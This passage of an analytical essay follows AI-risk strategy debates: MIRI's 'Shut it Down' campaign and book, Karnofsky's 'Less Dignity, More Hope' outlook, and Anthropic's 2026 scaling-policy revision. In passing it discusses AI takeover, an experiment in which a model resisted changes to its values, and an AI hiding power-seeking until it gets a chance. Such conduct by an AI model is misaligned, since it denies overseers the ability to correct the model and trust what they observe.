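The April post was still affecting MIRI's reputation. Another reader called the new strategy a welcome change from a "misrepresentative resignation to death". The reader then apologised for the remark but left it up because more people had agreed with it than disagreed. Someone replied that the April post had been needlessly confusing, but that people generally found MIRI honest.

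In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as "Shut it Down", which meant convincing the major powers to end the development of frontier AI worldwide. The following year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a *New York Times* bestseller. They argued that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They also wrote that the situation is "not hopeless", because people can still prevent anyone from building it. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book.

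The book shares the April post's view of what happens if development continues, but it treats stopping as a real option. In 2022 Yudkowsky offered people a way to keep working while expecting to lose, whereas in 2025 he and Soares asked voters and officials to change the outcome. MIRI reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but considered it too early to judge the book's effect.

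Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that its core argument had hardly changed since 2008, even though AI had changed completely. At that time, Yudkowsky expected people to program AI systems by hand and doubted that neural networks would achieve much. Modern systems learn from human writing, which Collier thought might make them more likely to absorb human values.

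Duncan Sabien replied that Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI. He said that any system powerful enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be hard to align, and that one nobody had designed in detail would be harder still. He compared the forecast to predicting that a strong chess computer will win without being able to predict its moves. A critic answered that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies", and that the stronger claim needs an account of how actual AI systems work.

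The critic was right that the two claims need different amounts of evidence. The dispute also helps explain why years of new evidence haven't brought the sides closer to agreement. Karnofsky's estimate of the odds depends on details such as how long the training tasks are and how accurately people judge the results, so new information about training can change it. MIRI expects the same outcome from nearly any method that produces enough capability, so evidence about today's weaker systems affects its view much less.

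At the end of 2025, MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and give more help to others raising the alarm. It expected to spend about $8 million that year, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that covered much of its governance work.

### Karnofsky's "less dignity, more hope"

In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in the year he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky restated his view in stronger terms. On a scale of 0 to 10, he rated humanity's handling of AI "probably pretty close to a 0". He was happy for companies to rush ahead with almost any other technology and fix problems as they came up. But he said AI might become the second kind of being, after humans, that could transform the world, and companies were racing to build it for money. According to the programme's summary, he still thought there was a roughly even chance that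 things would go well if people stayed reckless.

The earlier 10% figure was a minimum and covered only AI takeover, while the even odds in 2025 were for a good outcome in general, so his odds had not necessarily risen from 10% to 50%.

Karnofsky gave COVID-19 as one example of how technology can rescue people who respond badly to a crisis. He thought most of the policy response made little sense and may have been harmful, but scientists quickly produced a vaccine that prevented much of the damage. Soares and Christiano had taken the same pandemic as evidence of how badly institutions cope, which Karnofsky could agree with. The argument is weaker for AI, because researchers could test vaccines before relying on them and the virus was not trying to deceive anyone.

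About six months before the interview, Karnofsky had circulated a private document called "Less Dignity, More Hope". "Less dignity" referred to the political response to AI. In 2023 leading scientists and company heads had warned publicly about extinction, and Britain had held an international summit. Since then, even moderate attempts at regulation had met fierce hostility, and some American politicians had tried to block state rules on AI without putting federal rules in their place.

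His hope was technical, and came partly from the years researchers had already had to study interesting but controllable systems and partly from training on fairly short tasks. At the time of the document, he had seen almost no power-seeking behaviour, apart from one debatable experiment in which a model resisted changes to its values. He also suggested that an AI that wants power but can't get it won't try, so training never rewards it for trying, and the desire may fade or never develop. This is plausible if training removes drives that serve no purpose. But if the AI is only waiting for a chance, training has no bad behaviour to correct, so the desire might survive unnoticed.

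His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought a good outcome still sounded unlikely, because humanity has to survive several dangers besides AI takeover. People might misuse AI, seize power with it, or treat AI systems terribly, and AI might produce destructive inventions. If each of these four dangers independently has a 15% chance of ruining the future, humanity has about a 52% chance of escaping them all, so even odds of a good outcome would require takeover to be almost impossible. If each has a 5% chance, humanity escapes all four about 81% of the time, and a 61% chance of avoiding takeover is enough for even odds.

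Karnofsky answered that the dangers are not independent, because capable and cooperative AI could help with all of them. He also thought people were too quick to count harm as catastrophe. Industrialisation caused much suffering without ending civilisation, and he thought most people who gained the power to rule the world would probably want it to prosper. He considered a human power grab a serious and neglected risk, but did not think it was 50% likely.

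When Wiblin asked whether people should pursue small improvements or a complete change in how governments treat AI, Karnofsky said he liked both. Modest safety measures let people try out rules that governments might later make compulsory, and public alarm puts pressure on companies to adopt modest measures. He hoped the people campaigning for an ambitious international regime would succeed, though he thought some of them were ineffective. He also said there was no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, so although he thought luck might work, he did not consider it an acceptable plan.

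Karnofsky disagreed more sharply with people who think it is wrong to work at a leading AI company. They often assume that every company would like to slow down but fears the others won't. He said many developers don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. If they stayed, they could invent cheap safety measures that competitors might copy. This is an argument against a few people withdrawing by themselves, but not against the enforced worldwide halt that MIRI wants, which would also bind developers who would rather race.

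### Karnofsky's defence of softer commitments

In 2026 Karnofsky had to apply this view to a company's rules when he led the work on the February revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's earlier promise to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key promises if competitors made no similar ones.

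According to GovAI, Anthropic had another reason besides competition. The old rules gave the company an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because the announcement would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a good reason, since a safety rule does harm if it discourages a company from reporting danger. But a company can remove that incentive without giving up the promise, by letting outsiders judge whether a model has reached that level.

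Critics focused on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Karnofsky now considered specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals, and noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made those commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled employees saying that people should hold Anthropic to the policy as an explicit commitment, but thought Karnofsky had been clear and consistent. Another disagreed because Karnofsky had earlier written a report in favor of "if-then commitments", which are promises to add certain safeguards if AI gains certain abilities.

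Karnofsky could, without contradiction, want the whole industry to make such promises and still think one company shouldn't bind itself alone. The change also fits his second headspace, in which an imperfect measure is worth having if it improves the odds a little. But outsiders will find it much harder to tell when a company has stopped trying to reach a goal than when it has broken a specific promise.
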